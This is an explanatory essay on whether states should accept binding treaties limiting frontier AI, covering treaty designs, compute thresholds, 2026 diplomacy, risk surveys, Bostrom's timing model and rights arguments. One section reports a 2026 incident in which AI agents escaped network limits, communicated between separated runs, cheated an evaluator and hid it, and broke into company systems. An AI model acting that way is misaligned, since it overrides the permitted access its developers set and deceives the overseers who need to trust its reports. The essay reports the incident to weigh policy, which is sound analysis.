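# Whether states should accept binding international limits on frontier AI: the arguments and how to judge them

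## What a state is being asked to accept

A binding treaty on frontier AI would legally require states to limit the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. No such treaty exists, but researchers and campaigners have been drafting proposals since 2023, mostly because they fear that someone will build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all intellectual tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. Supporters argue that no country can protect itself from such a system by restraining only its own companies. Opponents doubt the danger, expect rivals to cheat, or object to giving foreign officials a say over a technology on which a country's wealth and military strength may come to depend.

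The drafts ask for very different things, so no one can sensibly support or oppose "an AI treaty" without knowing which one is meant. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states ban every AI system above a fixed amount of computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let development continue under audit and have states halt it only if the auditors find the risk unacceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, goes furthest. It would stop all large training runs and much of the research behind them, potentially for decades.

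### How a state becomes bound

A treaty is an agreement between states, normally in writing, that creates obligations under international law. The rules for making treaties are set out in another treaty, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under these rules, a treaty binds only the states that have agreed to it, called parties, and creates no duties for other states, called non-parties.

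A state usually consents to a treaty in two steps. Its representative first signs the text, but signing alone commits the state to little more than not undermining the treaty while it decides whether to ratify. Ratification is the state's formal confirmation, and many constitutions give the legislature a part in it. In the United States, the president needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present. The treaty enters into force once the number of states set in its text have ratified it, which can take years. A treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, capping underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, did not enter into force until 1990.

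From then on, the rule is *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept". Each party must carry out the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to do so. Unlike a treaty, a voluntary commitment such as a summit declaration creates no legal obligation.

The rule has no police force to enforce it. A citizen who breaks a contract can be taken to court without their consent, but the International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or the use of force, but any of its five permanent members can block it, including the United States and China, the leading AI powers. Enforcement therefore falls mostly to the parties themselves, who watch each other, protest, retaliate, and, as a last resort, withdraw. That is why the drafters spend so many pages on verification,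 the means by which parties check on one another.

### Why the drafts count computing power

A legal limit needs something to count, and most drafters have chosen training compute: the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while they produce a model. A modern AI model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, computers run data through the network and nudge the parameters, over and over, so that its predictions improve. Each nudge takes a great many multiplications and additions, and one such operation on decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. For language models a common rule of thumb is

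training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, thus takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The figure 10²⁴, a million billion billion, turns up again and again in the drafts.

Compute is a stand-in for the dangerous abilities that people fear. Scher and colleagues admit that they would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Its compute can be estimated in advance, and more compute has tended to bring more capability, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. Large-scale computing is also hard to hide, since training at the frontier takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Governments had already used compute thresholds. As Scholefield and colleagues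 recount, the European Union's AI Act puts models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a special risk category, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting duty at 10²⁶. Most of the treaty drafts set lower thresholds.

A fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that holds, after three years a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow what used to require 2.7 × 10²⁵. Progress can also be sudden. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own. Drafters could lower the cap regularly, as Miotti proposes, or also restrict research into better methods, as Scher and colleagues propose. Neither approach fully deals with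 developers' ability to get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which a limit on training does not count.

### The designs compared

| | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is limited | Development, possession and use of AI systems above a cap; human-level AI and superintelligence at any size | Development of models above a threshold, if audits find unacceptable risk | Large training runs, research toward superintelligence, and chip clusters outside monitored sites |
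| By what measure | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; regulation from 10²¹ | A compute threshold with no number yet, possibly alongside other measures | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; prior approval from 10²² |
| Who decides | The parties at a yearly conference, later an international agency | National AI safety institutes | The United States and China by consensus, with a technical body under them |
| When the limit ends | When the agency has compelling evidence that it can build such systems safely | Model by model, once the institutes find the risk acceptable | No date; when AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |

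The first and last columns of the table have similar headline numbers, but a state would have to do different things under each.

Under the agreement designed by Scher and colleagues, each party would have 120 days from its entry into force to find every cluster of AI chips on its territory more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025), move it into a declared facility, and hand over a register. The agreement allows smaller clusters because they are slow. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and, even at full capacity, about two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone planning a training run between those two figures, whether a university in Nairobi or a company in California, would have to submit the code and data beforehand. They would then need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors physically present at the site, and either country's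 inspectors could refuse.

Parties would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars. This goes further than a freeze, because between 50 and 100 models had already passed that limit by the middle of 2025. Scher and colleagues respond that arms treaties have cut below existing levels before, citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships. The restriction on research is perhaps more unusual. Parties would forbid work that advances AI toward superintelligence, and would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to monitor the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. They would also agree to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development in non-party states.

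An Executive Council can adjust all this. Its initial members are the United States and China, which may admit others. Until they do, a third country would consent once, at ratification, and then be bound by thresholds that two other governments can change. The drafters acknowledge that this reflects who has the chips and the laboratories. They also acknowledge drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, and the risk that secrets leak through inspections. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed legal status complicates the question of who can be a party. The drafters suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan declares itself bound by the rules and lets international inspectors in without being a party.

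Miotti's text is now mainly of historical interest because it would have states prohibit the possession and use of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as their development. In 2023 that would have covered a handful of models. Since then developers have published many models of this size for anyone to download, so a state that accepted the clause today would be outlawing software already on private computers. Scher and colleagues gave up on recalling such models and would ban only large-scale further training of them. Such a treaty gets harder to write each year, though those who drafted one in 2025 still thought it would work if states adopted it promptly.

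Scholefield and colleagues ask for the least up front, since their treaty forbids nothing outright. Above the threshold, AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) would examine a model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would have to know who their customers are. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the states parties would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

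This is easier to sign, but it depends almost entirely on the auditors. Scholefield and colleagues report that testing AI models is an immature science, and they quote the British institute's warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They partly address this by saying the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, so a developer with inconclusive results ought to stop. An institute seems unlikely to halt its own country's leading company over inconclusive results, and the proposal gives no outside body the power to overrule it.

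### The binding law that exists

The only treaty so far devoted specifically to AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, including to countries outside Europe, and takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. Parties commit to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law. Their duties cover transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, risk assessment and remedies for people harmed by AI systems.

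The convention does not limit what anyone may build. It leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with rights or democracy. It also excludes national defence, does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect national security, and lets each party choose how to address the conduct of private companies. Its closest provision to a limit is a duty to assess whether certain *uses* of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. Training a more powerful model is not a use, so a company could do so in secret, at any scale, without putting its government in breach. Scholefield and colleagues list the convention among international efforts that many researchers consider insufficient, because so many of them rely on voluntary commitments or broadly worded principles.

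### Where governments stand

In September 2026 several governments took positions within a few days of each other. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on the 21st, is an appeal led by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. It appeared with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. The appeal stayed open for others to join, and press counts vary slightly. The next day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India had not signed.

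The signatories write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They want companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also say UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. These measures are close to what Scholefield and colleagues propose and fall far short of a ban. The commitment is legally voluntary. It is also cautious, because only a state can make a test mandatory, yet the leaders address that request to companies and ask states only to explore creating the institution.

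President Trump rejected international governance of AI in the same week. He has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Then, during Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026). Some compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

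*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on the site ChinaTechNews.com, reproduces both official texts. The White House version uses "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the Chinese version uses "AI". The two presidents did not set up talks about superintelligence in the treaty drafters' sense, although their officials could still raise it.

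China called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). The next round was due in November. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had been launched. Later that month Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). These contacts are between the two governments whose participation matters most, but they concern conversation, emergencies and the conduct of war, and leave each country free to train whatever AI it likes.

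Other governments also continued to discuss international cooperation on AI. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the United Kingdom's coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of 12 November covers international governance. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued three days earlier, is another declaration without legal force.

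Both of the 2025 drafts depend on the United States and China joining, and Scher and colleagues wrote plainly that the political will for their agreement did not exist. The events of 2026 give little reason to think it does now. But that is a forecast about what governments will do, and it leaves open what they ought to do, or what a smaller state should say if a larger one asks it to sign. Someone judging the case has to work through these questions:

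1. How much danger must supporters show before a state should accept limits like these, and who has to do the showing?
2. Do people have basic rights, the kind that every other right depends on, that would oblige their governments to limit frontier AI?
3. What does international law already require of a state whose companies may cause serious harm abroad?
4. Would a treaty leave a state safer than racing ahead, or than deterring its rivals?
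5. Is each state better off building whatever the others do, or would each hold back if it could trust the rest to do the same?
6. People can escape lawlessness by founding a state. Does the same reasoning apply to states themselves?
7. Why should the limits be binding law when voluntary commitments are so much easier to get, how long should they last, and when may a party withdraw?
8. Are the terms fair to countries with no frontier AI of their own, and can they be squared with sovereignty?
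9. May the parties compel a state that refuses to join, and by what means?
10. Do the answers, taken together, support one of the designs above, something weaker, or no treaty at all?

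## How much danger has to be shown first

A government that signed the strictest of these agreements would give up technology it might badly want, so it can fairly ask what danger justifies the sacrifice. The answer depends on its reason for signing. Supporters argue from basic rights, national security, and collective action (the idea that states can achieve together what none can achieve alone), and each argument rests on a different claim about the danger.

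| Argument | What must be true of the danger | Smallest harm that would do |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rights | Developers impose a serious risk on people who have not agreed to it | A real chance of many deaths, in any country |
| Security | The danger threatens states themselves, including the one that builds the AI | Something on the scale of losing a major war |
| Collective action | The harm crosses borders, and a state that holds back alone pays for it | Any harm that states would pay to avoid but cannot prevent separately |

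None of these arguments depends on human extinction being possible, but smaller harms support only weaker limits. If AI agents break into foreign computer systems, that may be reason enough for shared testing rules. Governments would need to show a much greater danger to justify stopping AI research for decades.

### What AI researchers expect

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers. It invited people who had published at leading AI conferences, and more than 2,700 replied, about 15% of those it contacted. For one question, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median respondent gave 5% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

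Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% on two of them and 10% on the third. Opinions varied widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 38% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of such an outcome. Its own model assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe.

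Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* sets out critics' case that the survey makes researchers sound more frightened than they are. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that everyone who finished the survey answered in two different ways, and that all four versions of the question gave similar results. But the version with the 10% median asked only about extinction or disempowerment that happens because humans cannot control AI, while one of the versions with a 5% median asked about the same outcomes from AI advances of any kind, which should be at least as likely. Different people answered the two versions, but the gap suggests they were choosing round numbers.

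Wording matters even more when researchers can raise their own worries. The headline of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) comes from a University College London survey that asked open questions. The 3% is a share of researchers, so it is compatible with the 5% figure, which is a probability of extinction. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still mention job losses first.

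These answers are weak evidence of how large the risk is, because they are three years old and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. They are better evidence that many people in the field consider the risk serious, which matters to the rights argument because the rest of the world never agreed to take that risk.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. An agent is a model that carries out a long series of actions by itself. These agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. This account comes from *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of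 Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025.

OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI now attributes it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" and calls it the most severe such activity it has found from its models. A model is misaligned when it pursues something its developers did not intend.

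The panel published its brief on 21 September 2026 and warned in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". By loss of control, the experts mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer an AI agent, keep it within limits or shut it down. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that researchers had long named a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it as the three conditions for loss of control, and that all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but said that this uncertainty was not evidence that the systems would stay controllable.

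Anthony Aguirre, who heads the campaign group Future of Life Institute, went further and said that AI companies "have already lost control of their products" (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). By the panel's definition, that is partly true of this case, because OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for a time, but people did stop them.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the break-in was a failure of oversight by a company, and that talk of "loss of control" draws attention away from corporate liability, a remedy governments already know how to use. The panel concedes part of this, saying the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. Careless security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to hide what they were doing, which is the behaviour that would matter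 in a more capable system.

The incident supports the claim that agents can adopt goals that conflict with their instructions and act on those goals against outsiders. This gives the collective action argument some initial support, but a break-in at a software company is far less serious than a threat to the survival of states.

### How fast the models are improving

Four days before the Paris Call, another group of outsiders reported on how much time governments may have. They were researchers from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, had let them spend eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that most of what the public knows about AI risk comes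 from the companies themselves. METR accepts free use of the models for its research, but no payment.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this mainly on an index that combines a model's scores on many standard tests. Scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively guesses that help from AI itself accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

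The estimate is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Results on tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the researchers had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence. Still, bias toward alarm seems unlikely to explain the estimate, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

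Faster progress does not by itself mean danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But the assessment does change the timetable. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. It may well not compound, but the 1974 treaty on nuclear tests took sixteen years to enter into force, so a government that waits for firm proof of danger before it starts negotiating could easily be too late.

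### What waiting would cost

Delay can also lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might save many of them by curing diseases and reversing ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Bostrom takes the danger seriously, and did much to spread the fear of superintelligence.

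The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence they would have 1,400, because everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, still far above the median researcher's estimate.

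But few supporters of a treaty want to wait forever, so it is more useful to compare launching now with launching later. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% and safety research lowers it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year cuts the risk to 18%, which saves 164 million lives on average in a population of 8.2 billion. About 62 million people die during that year. Launching immediately would save at most 80% of them on average, or 50 million, because it has a 20% chance of killing them too. That is far fewer than 164 million, so waiting is clearly better.

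If the risk instead starts at 5%, waiting a year lowers it by half a percentage point, which saves an expected 41 million lives but loses up to 59 million, so waiting is worse. Waiting is also worse at a starting risk of 20% if research lowers that risk by only a hundredth of its level each year, because the year then saves an expected 16 million lives and loses up to 50 million.

Bostrom calculates how long a wait would give people alive today the most expected years of life:

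| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

These waits are probably too short, even if one accepts the rest of the model. Bostrom gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year because that rate produces an average of 40 more years of life. In reality, about 0.75% of people die each year, since most people alive today are young or middle-aged. With the real rate in the same equations, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year grows from 8 months to about 11 years. Accounting for the aging of today's population would make it somewhat shorter.

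The best delay also depends on how much people value distant years. If they value each future year 3% less than the one before, the later centuries of a 1,400-year life count for little, and the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. Waiting would also do less harm if ageing could be slowed without superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that if people could expect the rate of age-related decline to drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to delay superintelligence for 50 years. Aguirre claims that controllable AI tools can cure diseases without superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues exempt medical technology from their ban. The more of superintelligence's benefits such tools can deliver, the weaker the case against a treaty.

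All these figures leave out future people. Bostrom omits them deliberately, and warns that judging which timeline is best overall would require considering other factors. If future generations count, humanity's survival matters most. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity before superintelligence can help prevent it. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), waiting stops being worthwhile roughly when another year would lower the AI risk by no more than that year's background risk. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best wait in the example above is about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is under 1%. Binder still found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity". Counting future people makes a long pause easier to defend, but a permanent ban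 remains hard to justify on these numbers.

Delay would also have an economic cost. If frontier AI would raise world growth by one percentage point, starting a year late would leave output about 1% lower in every later year, which is more than a trillion dollars a year at the world economy's current size. The loss would be enormous, but unlike extinction, it would leave people able to recover.

Bostrom also considers when a pause should happen. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to study, so for many settings of his model, the best course is to develop the system quickly and then hold it for some months or a few years before full deployment. A fixed cap on training compute would rule this out, while a treaty that halts models after an audit might allow it. The plan assumes that a finished system is safe to keep while people study it, but OpenAI's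 agents were still in training and testing when they broke into another company, and OpenAI used the model mainly responsible only internally.

### Whether the danger is too speculative for law

Sceptics object that people made up the inputs to this arithmetic. No one has seen a superintelligence, so the 5% is an opinion, and so is every figure for how quickly research might lower it. They argue that a government that restricts companies and scientists on this basis is basing law on guesses, and that it may neglect the harm AI already does through discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to workers' rights.

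Supporters of a treaty answer that governments often legislate against great harms whose chances are far smaller than 5%. Aviation regulators require manufacturers to show that any failure likely to destroy an airliner will happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The Netherlands long required the dykes around its western cities to withstand a flood that engineers expected once in 10,000 years.

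The examples show that governments can legislate against a danger even when its probability is low. They are less help in answering the sceptics' actual complaint, because engineers could estimate those risks from records of broken parts and past floods, and no such record exists for superintelligence. The law on new medicines is a closer comparison. Regulators can keep a drug off the market without proving that it is dangerous, because the company that wants to sell it has to show that it is acceptably safe. Lawmakers put the burden on the company because no one knows the risk of an untested drug. Similar reasoning supports the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm.

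Drug laws let companies do research under supervision, so the comparison fits the audits that Scholefield and colleagues propose much better than a ban on research. There must also be some evidence that a danger is real, or anyone could stop any technology by imagining a way for it to kill everybody. The 2026 break-in provides some evidence for AI, because agents worked against their instructions and concealed it. The panel also found that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. This seems enough to require developers to show that their systems are safe before they go further, particularly as they hold most of the evidence. If outsiders had to prove the danger first, a company could protect itself by redacting more.

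A halt lasting decades needs a stronger case. Its supporters have to show either that the risk is high or that future generations should weigh heavily in the decision. They also have to show that the extra years would make AI safer, which is where the evidence is thinnest. Researchers have given thousands of estimates of the risk, but nobody has measured how much a year of delay would reduce it. The sceptics' objection that extinction is speculative also applies to the benefits they weigh against a halt, since a life expectancy of 1,400 years is at least as speculative. Someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy cannot count the loss of its cures against the treaty, only the loss of the more ordinary AI that the treaty would also prevent.

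## The argument from basic rights

Calculations like Bostrom's add up the gains and losses of everyone alive, so a large enough benefit to some people can outweigh a danger to others. As the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out, someone who reasons this way sees no moral difference between accepting a serious danger for one's own benefit and exposing another person to it, but most people see one. If they are right, a company that endangers billions of people may wrong them even when the total gains outweigh the losses, and governments may have to intervene.

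A good place to start is Henry Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980), a book about poverty and American foreign policy.

### What Shue argued

Shue, an American philosopher, wanted to show that people have as strong a claim to food as to safety from violence. He starts by defining a moral right as a justified demand that society guarantee a person's actual enjoyment of something against standard threats.

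Under this definition, society must guarantee that people can actually enjoy a right. A right that exists only on paper does not meet this standard, and people who are safe only because nobody has chosen to attack them do not have a guarantee of safety. The guarantee needs to cover only standard threats, which are serious dangers that people can foresee and do something about. A city without police therefore fails its residents in a way that a city hit by a freak accident does not.

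A right is basic if people cannot enjoy any other right without it. Shue gives the example of people who have a right to assemble peacefully, but are often beaten by thugs when they do. Some may still go and get home unhurt, but they do not enjoy assembly as a right, because anyone willing to use violence can take it from them. The same is true of voting, worship or owning a house. So if people have a right to anything, they must also have a right to physical security. This argument would not persuade someone who thinks that nobody has any rights, but few governments publicly take that position.

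Shue makes a parallel argument for subsistence, which includes food, shelter and basic health care. The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected that a starving person could still enjoy a right not to be tortured. Shue answered that someone with no other way to eat might have to accept torture in exchange for food, so the right would offer them little protection.

Every basic right carries three duties: to avoid depriving people of what they have a right to, to protect them from being deprived by others, and to aid those who have been deprived. Shue illustrates them with a landowner who stops growing beans for a village and signs a contract to grow flowers for export. Flowers take fewer workers, beans become more expensive, and the children of the labourers who lose their jobs go hungry. Nobody in the story breaks the law or means any harm, so Shue thinks the duty to protect includes both enforcement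 and designing institutions that do not create strong incentives to deprive others.

### From a right to a treaty

Shue was not writing about AI, so a supporter of a treaty has to add several steps:

1. Everyone has a basic right to physical security, and therefore a claim to protection against standard threats to it. (Shue)
2. Frontier AI development in a few countries exposes people everywhere to a grave threat. (Added)
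3. This is a standard threat, and exposing people to it wrongs them even if no harm follows. (Added)
4. Most people's own governments cannot protect them from it by acting alone. (Added)
5. When existing institutions fail to protect a basic right, those who can build better ones ought to do so. (Shue, who had poverty in mind)
6. So states owe people everywhere a common institution that can keep the threat in check. (Added)

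The claim that governments cannot manage alone is the easiest to defend. Zambia could ban AI without affecting a training run in California. It could protect its banks and hospitals against cyberattacks, which would help with smaller dangers but not with the loss of control that treaty supporters fear most. Even the United States could stop only its own companies by law, not Chinese ones.

It is harder to say why the American or Chinese government should owe anything to a Zambian. Shue admits in a note that philosophers disagree about whether rights are claims on everyone or only on one's own society, and he spends a chapter arguing for the wider view. A treaty supporter can avoid part of this dispute, because many people who doubt that the United States must feed Zambians would still agree that it must not let its companies kill them.

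The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues in *The international significance of human rights* (2000) that human rights are claims on the rules under which people live, including the rules of the international order. He holds that people have a duty not to help impose those rules on others if feasible reforms would make human rights significantly more secure. At present the rules let a government allow a dangerous project without asking anyone abroad. On Pogge's view, an American who supports this arrangement is helping to impose it on Zambians, not merely failing to rescue them. But the duty applies only if there is a feasible alternative, and a treaty that the leading AI powers would never join might not count as one.

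Woodward (2002), in *Shue on Basic Rights*, objects that Shue's theory leads to a duty to establish a world government, whose coercive power would then undermine other rights the theory is supposed to guarantee. A treaty on one technology is much more limited than a world government, but the objection still applies to some extent to any institution strong enough to inspect laboratories and stop research. Whoever proposes such an institution should explain what would keep it from abusing that power.

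### Whether a risk can violate a right

Frontier AI may never kill billions of people. If it never does, would taking that risk still have violated people's rights?

Robert Nozick, an American libertarian, raised the general problem of how rights apply to risk in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If people have a right not to be killed, and any chance of killing someone violates it, nobody may drive a car. Reeves (2015), in *Standard Threats*, points out that even making coffee on a gas stove could blow up the neighbours. If only certain death counts, a person may fire into a crowd as long as they might miss. A fixed limit in between looks arbitrary. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whom Reeves quotes, imagines a harpoon gun with a dial that sets the chance of its firing. If pulling the trigger is wrong at 73%, it is hard to see why it would be fine at 72%.

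Reeves gives a good reason to reject one possible solution, which is to say that only harm violates rights and that risks which come to nothing violate none. A gunman might fire into a crowd, knowing that there is a 99% chance of killing someone, and hit nobody. A careful hunter, shooting where hunting is allowed, might accidentally hit a passer-by. If only harm counts, the hunter has violated a right and the gunman has not. Such a right would also be useless to anyone deciding what to do, because nobody could know whether an action violated it until afterwards, or at all if the action caused human extinction.

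Reeves concludes that human rights mostly protect people against risk itself. If a government in an earthquake zone never checks whether buildings are safe, it violates its people's rights even if the next earthquake happens to injure no one.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that people who are put at risk but escape harm still lose some autonomy, an idea he develops in *Imposing Risk* (2017) into a right against being put at risk. Someone who sets traps on land where other people might walk takes safe choices away from them, even if they never go there or learn about the traps. Imposing a risk on people narrows their options in a similar way.

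Anthony Sebok, a law professor, was not persuaded by an earlier version of this argument. On the review site Jotwell (2013), he describes a case in which someone aims a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person eating dinner and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and the diner notices nothing. The diner still has the same options as before, so it is hard to see how the act reduced the diner's autonomy.

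Sebok may be right that the diner lost nothing lasting, but the shooter may still have violated the diner's rights, because the shooting was wrong before anyone knew how it would turn out. Frontier development also differs from a single shot because companies start new training runs all the time. If these runs are dangerous, people never get back the options they had before.

Supporters still have to show that catastrophe from AI is a standard threat. Shue never fully explained the term, and Reeves notes that the philosopher James Nickel emphasises dangers people have already experienced. On that reading, break-ins by AI agents would count but extinction would not. Reeves would count a less probable danger if it would do more damage. This seems more sensible, since otherwise no one could have a right to protection from the first disaster of its kind.

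Reeves's account has its own difficulty with AI, because it treats a probability as an estimate of how often something happens in similar cases, and there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. But Reeves adds that ignorance is no excuse if a proper investigation would have revealed the danger. So at the very least, people have a claim to have developers look for dangers before exposing anyone to them.

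### Four tests for a teacher in Zambia

No one in Zambia is building frontier AI, and no developer has asked a teacher in Lusaka, the capital, for permission to do anything. Whether developers are violating the teacher's rights depends partly on which account of acceptable risk one prefers.

Nozick considered three ways to treat a risky activity: forbid it, allow it and compensate the people it harms, or allow it and compensate everyone it endangers. If the harm is extinction, the teacher would not be alive to receive compensation afterward. Compensating everyone for the danger would be too expensive. At $1 million per life, a low figure by the standards of American regulators, a person exposed to a 5% chance of death would be owed $50,000. Paying that to 8.2 billion people would cost $410 trillion, more than three times what the world economy produces in a year. Even a risk of one in a thousand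 would cost $8.2 trillion. Unless the danger is very small, prohibition is therefore the only workable option of the three.

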